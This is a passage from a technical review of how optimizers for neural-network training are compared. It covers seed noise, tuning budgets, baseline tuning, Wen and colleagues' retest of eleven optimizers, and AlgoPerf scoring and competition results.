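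Seed variance can also depend on the optimizer. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model architectures, reports that the standard deviation of loss across seeds is 1.31 thousandths of a bit per byte with AdamW and 0.62 with Muon. With one seed per model, a difference between two models must exceed 3.7 with AdamW, but only 1.7 with Muon, to be larger than two standard errors. Three seeds per model lower these thresholds to 2.1 and 1.0. An AdamW difference of 1.9 falls below the three-seed threshold, but it would have exceeded a threshold based on one standard deviation pooled across both optimizers. In the table above, by contrast, the NorMuon runs vary more than the AdamW runs, though three seeds are too few to establish that NorMuon has the higher seed variance.

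Fixing the seed doesn't remove the noise. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeats eight runs with the same nominal seed and settings, and the final losses differ from the originals by up to 0.0029, about one standard deviation in Ajroldi and colleagues' experiment. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can change as many predictions as using a new seed, although this depended on the length of training.

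Very short runs are much noisier. In *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), small language models trained briefly had a pooled standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, about 29 times the AdamW figure in *LoopTitan*. When a change only renamed a variable in the code, a check based on one run accepted it as an improvement 8 times in 20.

### Downstream scores

Developers also score pretrained models on downstream tests, such as exam questions, where noise is larger relative to the differences between models. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web text and reports a combined score on such tests for models with 400 million parameters. Over five seeds, the better method averaged 0.1539 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, or 2.5% of the score, compared with about 0.1% of the loss in the AdamW runs above. The better method's worst seed still beat the other method's best. But the single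 runs in the main results showed a gap of 0.0140, 14% larger than the average gap of 0.0123 over five seeds.

Averaging over many tests cancels much of the noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeats the last tenth of training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on three different sets of data. The standard deviation was as high as 0.9 points on a single test but 0.1 points on the average of ten. Complete retraining would probably produce larger deviations, since these three runs shared the first nine tenths of training.

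Using the same seeds for both methods may help too. For a 3-billion-parameter model, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports baseline averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds. Training first on artificial data raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points when both runs in each comparison used the same seed.

Models with similar average accuracy can still differ on many individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds of the same size, but models that differed only in their seed agreed only moderately on individual answers, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This resembles the independent errors Jordan found. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers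 in accuracy, and they were the only runs whose loss spiked suddenly during training. A standard deviation computed from a few ordinary runs would not reflect the risk of such failures.

Developers can estimate the noise in benchmark scores from the checkpoints of a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models of one billion parameters, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks on which these models' scores differed most were largely the same ones on which a single model's score varied most between its last few checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, one run's score moved within a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues recommend measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers, because this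 separates models better relative to the noise.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can be far less stable than pretraining. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, of which an estimated 0.21 would remain if the test set had unlimited new examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread came from real differences in quality between runs, and choosing the best of several runs would give a better model.

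In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) fine-tuned five language models with 100 seeds each. On sentiment in financial news, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across seeds, compared with 0.5 points from resampling the test examples. T5, another language model, was much steadier on yes-or-no questions, with 1.6 points across seeds and 1.2 from resampling. Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model separately, so poor settings may have caused some of the instability. Jordan cites earlier work suggesting that learning-rate warmup, longer training at a lower rate and Adam's bias correction can make BERT's fine-tuning steadier. Apparent seed noise can therefore depend partly on the optimizer and its tuning.

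In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they blamed disappointing accuracy on their training data, and built five more collections to fix it. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

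They estimate the error from using only 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points and describe the training variance as roughly twice as large, but this compares the range of scores across seeds with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the matching standard deviation is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 across seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and their 95% interval for the 4.4 runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The whole interval is above 1.7, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and two runs near 76 with one near 69 look more like an occasional failure. In the low run, the model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

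According to the paper, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. One effect of 6.9 points did hold up, because it was estimated from 15 separately trained models. Other measurements were stable even with three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words.

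### When one run is enough

Researchers who run each method only once often argue that their effect is too large to be noise, and for pretraining loss they are often right. With one run each, two standard errors of the gap equal 2√2σ, or about 2.8σ. At Ajroldi and colleagues' σ of 0.0027, that is 0.0076, which converts to a speedup of about 4% at R = 0.6 and 14% at R = 0.2 on the earlier illustrative curve. A 2× speedup in Wen and colleagues' largest model corresponded to a gap of 0.035. If seed noise is similar at that size, this gap is nine standard errors, so seed noise is very unlikely to explain why claims of 2× shrink when others retest them.

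The argument holds only if σ was estimated from repeated runs at a similar size, learning rate and batch size. If σ were three times as large, as Ajroldi and colleagues found at some settings, the threshold would rise to 0.023. The argument also assumes that the researcher did not pick the run from several and that training was stable. An unstable baseline run, like the low one in the Greek experiment, would produce a large gap even if the new optimizer were no better.

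Measuring small gaps reliably takes more than two or three seeds. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares six optimizers with AdamW on models that generate images, text or molecules, using three seeds, and counts a difference as resolved if it exceeds twice its standard error. But a standard error estimated from three pairs of runs is very uncertain. For two identical methods with normally distributed noise, the chance of a difference larger than t estimated standard errors is 1 − t/√(t² + 2), which is 18% at t = 2. The smallest resolved difference, which the paper calls marginal, is 2.2 standard errors, and one at least that large would arise by chance 16% of the time. The largest is 59 standard errors, and one at least that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

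These calculations don't account for how an optimizer's effect varies between workloads, which repeated runs on one dataset can't measure. *Early Memory Selection for Balanced Adam* (2026) tests a rule for choosing how far back Adam's moving averages reach, comparing it with one fixed value on eleven workloads. With three seeds each, the rule lowered validation loss by 0.37% for an image network on a subset of ImageNet and raised it by 2.1% for another network on photographs of cars, although it chose the same value both times. Across all eleven workloads, the rule improved results on three, made no difference on three and worsened them on five, and results were 0.1% worse on average.

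## Retesting claims against a fully tuned baseline

Running more seeds reduces the noise S in a measured gain but does not change the tuning difference T. To remove T, researchers have to repeat the comparison with both methods tuned equally carefully. Several groups have done this since 2019, and the published ranking or speedup usually changed.

### Optimizers that contain other optimizers

An optimizer that includes another as a special case can't do worse than it when both run at their best settings. SGD with momentum becomes plain SGD when the momentum coefficient is zero, so a full search over its settings also covers plain SGD. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) extends this argument to adaptive methods such as Adam.

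Adam contains momentum SGD only as a limit. It divides the averaged gradient by √v̂ₜ + ε. If ε is far larger than √v̂ₜ for every weight, the divisor is nearly the same everywhere and the adaptive scaling disappears. With β₁ = μ, and ignoring the correction for early steps, Adam's average mₜ equals (1 − μ)bₜ, where bₜ is momentum SGD's running sum. If α is Adam's learning rate, its step is then approximately

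(α/ε) mₜ = (α(1 − μ)/ε) bₜ

Setting α = εη/(1 − μ) gives ηbₜ, the step of momentum SGD with learning rate η.

If Adam loses to momentum SGD in a study, then, the researchers did not fully tune Adam. Such results were common. Wilson and colleagues (2017) reported that Adam was less accurate than SGD on every deep-learning task they tried. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of standard tasks for testing optimizers, included baseline results in which no single optimizer was best. Neither study tuned ε, and Adam can't imitate momentum SGD at the usual value of 10⁻⁸.

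Choi and colleagues repeated parts of both studies, first with the original narrow search and then with a wider one.

| Workload | Tuning only the initial learning rate | Tuning the other settings too |
|---|---|---|
| Image network on CIFAR-10 (from Wilson and colleagues) | Adam worse than SGD | Nearly identical |
| Image network on CIFAR-100 (from *DeepOBS*) | Adam worse than momentum SGD | Adam best, then momentum SGD, then SGD |
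| Text network on *War and Peace* (from *DeepOBS*) | SGD slightly better than Adam | Adam best, then momentum SGD, then SGD |

*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* gave each optimizer its own search space and 10, 50 or 100 random trials, depending on the workload. Within the error bars, no optimizer did worse than any of its special cases. The choice of optimizer hardly mattered on one small image network, but on a Transformer language model, Adam reached the target in 60% of the steps that momentum SGD needed. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four workloads, and the best ImageNet result came from a variant of Adam with ε = 9,475, almost a trillion times the default.

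Readers can use this argument to check any table of results, since a general method that loses to its own special case needed more tuning. The argument doesn't apply to pairs such as AdamW and Muon, neither of which contains the other, and Choi and colleagues found no consistent ranking among methods of that kind. It also makes small wins by extended versions of AdamW weaker evidence, because adding a hyperparameter can never make the best achievable result worse, so a researcher who tunes it for long enough should expect at least a tie.

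### Rankings at different tuning budgets

Tuning budgets are limited, and each extra hyperparameter makes good settings harder to find. Suppose good settings fill 40% of one optimizer's search space and 5% of another's, but the second optimizer's good settings are slightly better. Four random tries have an 87% chance of finding a good setting for the first optimizer and a 19% chance for the second. With fifty tries, the second optimizer's chance rises to 92%. The first optimizer therefore usually wins with four tries but loses with fifty.

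Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured this effect on nine tasks, most of them from *DeepOBS*. They treated the distribution a search draws its settings from as part of the optimizer. For each optimizer and task, they trained many models with randomly drawn settings and stored the results. They then simulated a search with a budget of B tries by drawing B stored results and keeping the best. Averaging over many simulated searches gives the quality a user can expect at that budget.

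Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget. On the classification tasks, it outperformed Adam with all four settings tuned, on average, until the budget passed 16 tries. The fully tuned version came within 2–3% of it at large budgets, while versions of SGD went from about 20% behind to about 10% behind as the budget grew.

These results seem to conflict with the inclusion argument because the two groups asked different questions. Choi and colleagues estimated how well each method can do after thorough tuning, and Teja S and colleagues how well it does after a few tries. Both groups also built prior knowledge into their searches. Choi and colleagues chose a search space for each workload by hand, after preliminary runs, and admit that they can't quantify the effort. Fewer than 20 trials were often enough within those spaces, but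 that count leaves out the work of finding them. Teja S and colleagues criticized this, yet they fitted their own distributions to earlier results on *DeepOBS* tasks and did not count that work in any tuning budget. Their range for ε also stopped at 1, far below 9,475.

A claim that one optimizer beats another is incomplete unless it states the tuning budget. Someone who can do only three tuning runs should give little weight to a ranking obtained with a hundred runs per optimizer. A company spending millions on one training run may care only about the ranking after long tuning.

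### Training for a fixed number of hours

A comparison between two equally tuned methods is still unfair if they are at different points in their learning-rate schedules. Suppose a new method's steps take 20% less time than the baseline's, and a researcher gives both methods 100,000 steps. The new method finishes after 8 hours and the baseline after 10. If the researcher compares them at 8 hours, the baseline's learning rate is still high, so its loss is worse than it would have been on an 8-hour schedule.

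In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this mistake in several papers on faster training. They retested six methods on BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. Every run's learning rate reached its minimum when the budget ran out. To compare runs on different machines, they used "reference system time", the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step on one reference machine. They tuned each method's hyperparameters on its pretraining loss and used three seeds for the downstream scores.

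At 24 hours, none of the six methods improved downstream performance over the baseline. With T5, AdamW scored 39.5 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.7 for Lion and 34.1 for Sophia. With BERT, Lion roughly matched AdamW on one collection of language tests (57.2 against 57.9) but was more than six points behind on another. Sophia still gave no speedup when its curvature estimates were not counted against the time budget.

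One method, layer stacking, did have an advantage in short training runs. It trains a shallow network first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one. Layer stacking raised the T5 score from 34.2 to 38.9 at 6 hours, but by 24 hours the baseline scored higher. A paper that accurately reported only the 6-hour result would have misled anyone planning a longer run.

The experiments are a limited test of Lion and Sophia. Each run used one GPU for at most a day, and the BERT and T5 recipes came from earlier work with AdamW. With the new optimizers, some BERT runs failed numerically until Kaddour and colleagues changed the number format, and T5 runs diverged or did poorly until the researchers added a rescaling step that AdamW also needs for T5. Other parts of the recipes, such as the batch size, may still have favored AdamW.

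### Eleven optimizers in three phases

Wen and colleagues carried out a much larger retest on language-model pretraining. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives:

- three variants that reduce noise in AdamW's updates: NAdamW, MARS and Cautious AdamW
- two that save memory: Lion and Adam-mini
- four matrix-based methods: Muon, its relative Scion, SOAP and Kron
- Sophia

The models followed the Llama 2 design and had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They were trained at Chinchilla ratios of 1×, 2×, 4× and 8× on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The main measure was final loss on separate web text.

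In the first phase, they tuned almost every hyperparameter. For AdamW, these were the learning rate, weight decay, warmup length, β₁, β₂, ε, batch size and the limit on gradient size. They used coordinate descent, starting each optimizer near the settings in its original paper and trying every value on a grid for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, then moved on to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until no change helped. They did this for the three smaller models at 1× and for the smallest also at 2×, 4× and 8×, which made six settings in total.

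In the second phase, the researchers used those results to shorten the search. They counted all configurations within 0.0064 of the best loss as near-optimal. They fixed a hyperparameter if one of its values appeared among the near-optimal configurations in all six settings. Otherwise, they treated it as scale-sensitive and kept tuning it. AdamW had four scale-sensitive hyperparameters (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate. They then tuned these in six more settings, the 300- and 520-million-parameter models at 2×, 4× and 8×.

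For the third phase, they fitted a formula to the best value h of each sensitive hyperparameter in the twelve settings:

h(N, D) = αN^(−A)D^(−B) + β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The formula supplied settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which was too expensive to tune fully each time. As a check, they ran a complete first-phase search for AdamW at that size and 1×. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best from that search.

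### How much a weak baseline adds

Many papers on new optimizers copied their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, including its peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters by changing only this learning rate. An optimizer no better than well-tuned AdamW would therefore appear up to twice as fast when compared with the untuned recipe. In their sweep for the 130-million-parameter model, the best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times the copied value.

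The same sweep suggests how a careful researcher can end up with a weak baseline. At 1×, the final loss was 3.550 with a learning rate of 0.004, 3.529 with 0.008 and 3.538 with 0.016. At 0.032, training failed with a loss of 7.781. Because too high a rate can ruin the run while too low a rate only raises the loss slightly, cautious researchers tend to choose low rates. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's rate but, according to Wen and colleagues, ended up with a low one because their software did not fully shuffle the data, which made higher rates unstable.

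Less prominent settings matter too. For the 300-million-parameter model, the AdamW search started with a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Based on a curve through AdamW's losses at that size, the total improvement is equivalent to a speedup of about 1.2×, close to what the better new optimizers offer.

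At 1.2 billion parameters and 1×, AdamW's best weight decay was 0.2, and using the conventional 0.1 raised the loss from 2.905 to 2.916. Muon reached 2.886, which makes it about 1.2× faster than the tuned AdamW baseline and about 1.3× faster than AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1.

Even a baseline with good hyperparameters can be at a disadvantage. *ARO* (2026), which introduces another matrix-based optimizer, notes that work storing the weights at low numerical precision shows unrealistically high speedups over AdamW. It also warns about comparisons that stop when the new method reaches the baseline's loss, because the new method may have started and finished its learning-rate decay earlier.

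### Why copied settings are unfair in both directions

Giving two optimizers the same learning rate and weight decay does not ensure a fair comparison, because the same value can have different effects in different update rules. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion.

Lion's high weight decay λ may follow from its update rule. Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so it moves every weight by the full learning rate η at each step. AdamW moves a weight by η times m̂ₜ/√v̂ₜ, and this ratio is usually well below 1 because noise partly cancels in the average m̂ₜ but not in the average of squares v̂ₜ. Lion therefore tends to need a smaller η. Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, so Lion then needs a larger λ to get the same shrinkage.

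A researcher who uses AdamW's weight decay for Lion or Kron will underrate the new method. Kron beat AdamW only with its own higher weight decay, so a comparison at a weight decay of 0.1 might have led researchers to reject Kron. Using a tuned new method's settings for AdamW weakens the baseline and exaggerates the gain. Readers often can't tell which method the settings came from, and so which method the comparison favors.

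Searching the same range for both methods doesn't solve the problem either. Choi and colleagues point out that Nesterov momentum, which looks one step ahead, tolerates higher momentum coefficients than ordinary momentum, although the two coefficients have the same name and almost the same role. If the shared range contains the best value for only one method, more tries within that range won't find the other's best value.

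Even small tuning errors can change how optimizers rank. With the 520-million-parameter model at 8×, SOAP lost its advantage over MARS when its learning rate was twice the best value.

### Rankings that change before the end

Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross several times while the learning rate was falling. One optimizer's loss could drop quickly at first, then level off and end higher than another's. Changing only the weight decay could produce this pattern. The gaps between optimizers also usually looked larger early in training than at the end. Wen and colleagues therefore advise comparing only final checkpoints.

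Some of the highest published speedups were measured in runs with unusual lengths or learning-rate schedules. The experiments for SPlus, a relative of Shampoo, used a constant learning rate, and those for SWAN and DION trained for less than 1× Chinchilla. Wen and colleagues think matrix-based methods may have a larger advantage in such short runs.

### The gains that remained

After tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured in training tokens. The four matrix-based methods were the fastest, at roughly 1.3 times AdamW's speed on models up to 520 million parameters. NAdamW, MARS and Cautious AdamW gave smaller gains. Lion and Adam-mini, whose main purpose is to save memory, were at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster.

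Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as the models grew. The table shows the gap between their final losses and the equivalent speedup, calculated using the token-equivalent formula with a separate curve through the four AdamW losses at each model size.

| Parameters | Gap at 1× | Speedup at 1× | Gap at 8× | Speedup at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.065 | 1.4× | 0.022 | 1.4× |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 1.3× | 0.011 | 1.2× |
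| 520 million | 0.037 | 1.3× | 0.013 | 1.3× |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 1.2× | 0.004 | 1.1× |

The decline at 1× is much larger than seed noise would likely produce. The bottom-right figure is far less certain. If the seed variance is similar to what Ajroldi and colleagues measured on a smaller model, a gap of 0.004 between single runs could mean anything from a slight slowdown to a speedup of about 1.3×. Muon finished ahead at all four data amounts for this size, by 0.019, 0.009, 0.007 and 0.004, so it probably has some advantage in loss.

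A 1.1× saving in tokens may save almost no time. Wen and colleagues counted tokens because earlier work had kept the overhead of a matrix-based step below 10%, but overhead close to that limit would cancel nearly all of the saving. The lower loss also did not improve downstream scores. At 8×, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.15 on ten tests with AdamW, 66.98 with Muon and 66.70 with NAdamW.

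The best matrix-based method also seemed to depend on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues report that Muon led at lower data-to-model ratios and that SOAP and Kron overtook it at 8× or more. With 130 million parameters at 1×, Muon's loss was 0.023 lower than SOAP's. At 8×, the three methods' losses differed by at most 0.002 on each of the three smaller models, and at 16× SOAP's loss was 0.001 lower than Muon's on both sizes tested. Muon's lead disappeared with more data, but the differences at 8× and 16× are too small to establish that SOAP or Kron is better.

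To look beyond 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for each optimizer's final loss. It predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1×. Putting their fitted constants into the formula gives losses of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.005 and 0.003, so the prediction is better read as a tie. It also extrapolates to a model almost six times larger than any in the data.

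### What equal tuning left open

Coordinate descent can stop at settings that only a joint change would improve. Xin found that good combinations of learning rate and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal. There, raising either setting alone makes the loss worse, but raising one and lowering the other might improve it. The search also ignored improvements of 0.003 or less, and several of these together could exceed the 0.004 gap at 1.2 billion parameters. The missed improvements could favor either method.

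Extrapolated settings are another weak point, since the full check at 1.2 billion parameters covered only AdamW. At that size, SOAP finished well behind AdamW with 1× the data (2.940 against 2.905), but slightly ahead at 2×, 4× and 8×. Poor predicted settings or an unstable run would explain this reversal better than a real weakness that disappears when the data doubles. *ARO* recommends tuning the learning rate directly at each size for this reason, though the compute needed rises steeply for large models trained on a lot of data.

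The retest removed most of the tuning difference T, but it could not measure how the gains vary across other kinds of workload, because all the models belonged to one family and trained on one mixture of text. Semenov and colleagues (2025), who used smaller batches in their most thorough tests, ranked MARS above Muon. *OmniOpt* (2026) has since added tests on long texts and on other architectures.

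The decline with scale may also apply only to the versions tested. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, where ordinary Muon with weight decay gave about 10%. For Muon's modified weight decay, Xin found that the share of the apparent gain that remained after tuning instead grew with scale, from about 10% to 21% as the number of parameters active for each token increased eightfold. The best settings for the two versions also differed more as size increased, so settings that are fair to both at one size may not be fair at the next.

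## Benchmarks that cover many tasks

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer thoroughly on one kind of workload. To find out how much an optimizer's advantage varies between workloads, researchers need to test optimizers on many different tasks, which leaves less computing time for tuning on each.

### Fifteen optimizers on eight problems

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) listed more than a hundred optimizers proposed for deep learning and tested fifteen of the most popular. They used eight problems from *DeepOBS*, including small image classifiers, networks that generate images, and a model that predicts the next character in *War and Peace*. They gave each optimizer four tuning budgets, which were its default settings alone or 25, 50 or 75 random settings. They also ran each optimizer with four learning-rate schedules (constant, cosine, cosine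 with restarts, and warmup-stable-decay). They tuned with one seed and then ran the best setting with ten seeds. The study took 53,760 runs, or 112 for each combination of optimizer, problem and schedule.

No optimizer won consistently, and the newer methods did not reliably beat Adam. Nesterov momentum often did better than Adam on image classification. RMSProp, an older relative of Adam, was consistently near the top on the text problem. Some methods that did well elsewhere did badly on the image-generating networks. A developer who tested on only one of these problems could have reported a different winner depending on which one they chose.

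Schmidt and colleagues remark that the spread of results across optimizers looked much like the spread from retuning a single optimizer or rerunning it with new seeds. Running several optimizers at their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning one.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest. The study left out matrix-based optimizers, ImageNet and Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). It also ranked methods by final test accuracy or loss after a fixed number of passes through the data, so an optimizer that reached the same accuracy in half the time would have ranked no higher.

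### How AlgoPerf measures speed

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, designed AlgoPerf, a test of training speed, for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They object that the main evidence for an optimizer usually comes from the paper introducing it, and that the paper's authors choose the baseline. In AlgoPerf, developers submit code and the organizers run it.

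The original benchmark has eight workloads: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, classifying ImageNet photographs with two kinds of network (ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), recognizing speech with two kinds of network (Conformer and DeepSpeech), predicting properties of molecules, and translating text. Each workload has a target, such as an error rate. To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings for each of four standard optimizers, reran the best configuration with 20 seeds and took the median result. These runs had three quarters of the time competitors would get.

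A submission contains the rule for updating the weights, a method for selecting training examples, and a batch size for each workload. Developers may not change the network or write code that recognizes a workload and loads settings prepared for it. The organizers run every submission on the same type of machine and record the wall-clock time it takes to reach the target, so slow steps count against an optimizer.

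There are two sets of tuning rules. Under the external-tuning rules, developers supply a single range of hyperparameters, or a short list of settings, for all workloads. On each workload, the organizers try several settings and count only the fastest. Dahl and colleagues planned to try 20 settings, but the first competition allowed five. The organizers repeat the procedure with five seeds and take the median time. Under the self-tuning rules, the submission gets one run per seed, and any tuning counts toward its measured time. Most developers submit one fixed configuration.

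To combine the workloads, the organizers divide each submission's time by the fastest submission's time on the same workload. Call this ratio r, and let P(x) be the share of workloads on which a submission's r is at most x. A plot of P(x) is called a performance profile, and the score is the average height of the profile between 1 and 4:

score = (1/3) ∫₁⁴ P(x) dx

This is the same as giving a submission (4 − r)/3 points for each workload, or no points if it misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest, and then averaging. For example, suppose two optimizers compete on three tasks:

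| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer A | 10 hours | 10 hours | Misses target | (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 |
| Optimizer B | 15 hours | 15 hours | 10 hours | (0.83 + 0.83 + 1)/3 = 0.89 |

A's profile is flat at two thirds. B's starts at one third and jumps to 1 at x = 1.5. B scores higher although it is slower on two of the three tasks, because missing a target lowers the score far more than being 50% slower. Scores also depend on which other optimizers are compared. If a third optimizer finished task 1 in 3 hours, B would get no points for that task and its score would fall to 0.61.

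### The first competition and its held-out variants

Minor changes to a network can reverse the ranking of two optimizers. Dahl and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 3.8% with Nesterov momentum and 4.1% with AdamW. They then changed the stride (the distance the filters move between positions in the image) in the network's last block. AdamW's error was then 4.2%, but Nesterov's was 7.3% because training had become unstable. Adding a learning-rate warmup brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%.

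Dahl and colleagues designed three variants of each workload to discourage submissions that work only on the exact networks in the benchmark. Each variant made a change such as using a different activation function or normalization layer. Developers knew the possible variants, but the organizers chose which ones to use at random after submissions closed. The first competition used six variants, one per dataset. A submission that missed a variant's target, or took more than four times as long as the fastest submission, lost its points for the original workload.

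MLCommons received 18 submissions from ten teams and could score 15. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which took about 49,000 hours to produce on machines with eight GPUs. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer from Meta, won under the external-tuning rules with a score of 0.78. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the falling learning rate with a running average of the weights, scored 0.71. The baseline, AdamW with Nesterov momentum (NAdamW), scored 0.57.

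Shampoo needed 28% less time than the baseline on average, a speedup of 1.39×. The speedups on individual workloads, calculated here from the published times, varied widely:

| Workload | Baseline (share of time budget) | Distributed Shampoo | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 2.3× |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 2.1× |
| MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.5× |
| Click prediction | 0.94 | 0.65 | 1.4× |
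| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.2× |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.1× |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 1.05× |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | – |

A paper that tested only the molecule task would have correctly reported a speedup of 2.3×, and one that tested only DeepSpeech would have correctly reported 5%. If the seven completed workloads were a random sample of the tasks people train, the 95% interval for the typical speedup would be about 1.1× to 2.0×. Shampoo therefore probably has a general advantage over this baseline, but the size of that advantage is uncertain even with seven workloads. Some of the variation also comes from software, because the baseline ran in JAX and Shampoo in PyTorch, and the two frameworks differ in speed by up to 12% on these workloads.

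Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of workloads by leaving out one at a time. Shampoo stayed first unless they left out the molecule task, in which case Schedule-Free AdamW won. On a held-out variant of that task with an altered network, Schedule-Free AdamW used 61% of the time budget while the fastest submission used 12%, and this gap lost it the points for the original task too. Without the held-out variants, the top two would have scored 0.778 and 0.774, almost a tie. Both stayed ahead of the NAdamW baseline whichever workload was left out, so the evidence that they beat NAdamW is much stronger than the evidence that Shampoo beats Schedule-Free AdamW.

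Ignoring the variants would only have narrowed the gap at the top and swapped two lower-ranked submissions. The organizers proposed replacing the variants with one or two new workloads, because designing and running them took a lot of work and computing time. They concede that the variants may have deterred developers from fitting their methods to the known workloads, an effect that rescoring cannot reveal.

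Under the self-tuning rules, Schedule-Free AdamW scored 0.85 to the baseline's 0.82 and needed about 8% less time. The other four submissions scored 0.33 or less, and one reached no targets. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested a related group of optimizers on the same eight workloads. These optimizers set their own learning rate, so they should need less tuning. They did poorly with the default settings from the literature. The researchers then searched for settings that worked well across all eight workloads. The best methods improved greatly but still scored slightly below NAdamW tuned by a similar search. Because the search and the test used the same workloads, the result doesn't show how well any of these settings would work on others.

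### One configuration for nine workloads

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round, published in the fall of 2026. This round used only the self-tuning rules, with newer hardware and shorter time limits. The organizers scored 13 submissions on nine fixed workloads: the original eight and a language model trained on educational web text. Each submission had to use one configuration for all nine, though batch size could vary.

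| Rank | Submission | Score | Targets reached | Share of time budget used on language modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, revised (PyTorch) | 0.568 | 6 | Missed |
| 2 | "AdEMAMix", in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 0.519 | 6 | 0.38 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW, original (PyTorch) | 0.467 | 5 | Missed |
| 4 | NAdamW, earlier baseline (JAX) | 0.451 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, revised (JAX) | 0.441 | 5 | 0.32 |
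| 6 | Muon (PyTorch) | 0.423 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 7 | Schedule-Free AdamW, original (JAX) | 0.411 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 8 | NAdamW (JAX) | 0.384 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 9 | Cautious NAdamW (JAX) | 0.314 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 10 | Muon (JAX) | 0.285 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 11 | Lion (PyTorch) | 0.278 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix, working (PyTorch) | 0.246 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 13 | DiLoCo on one machine (JAX) | 0.130 | 2 | 0.59 |

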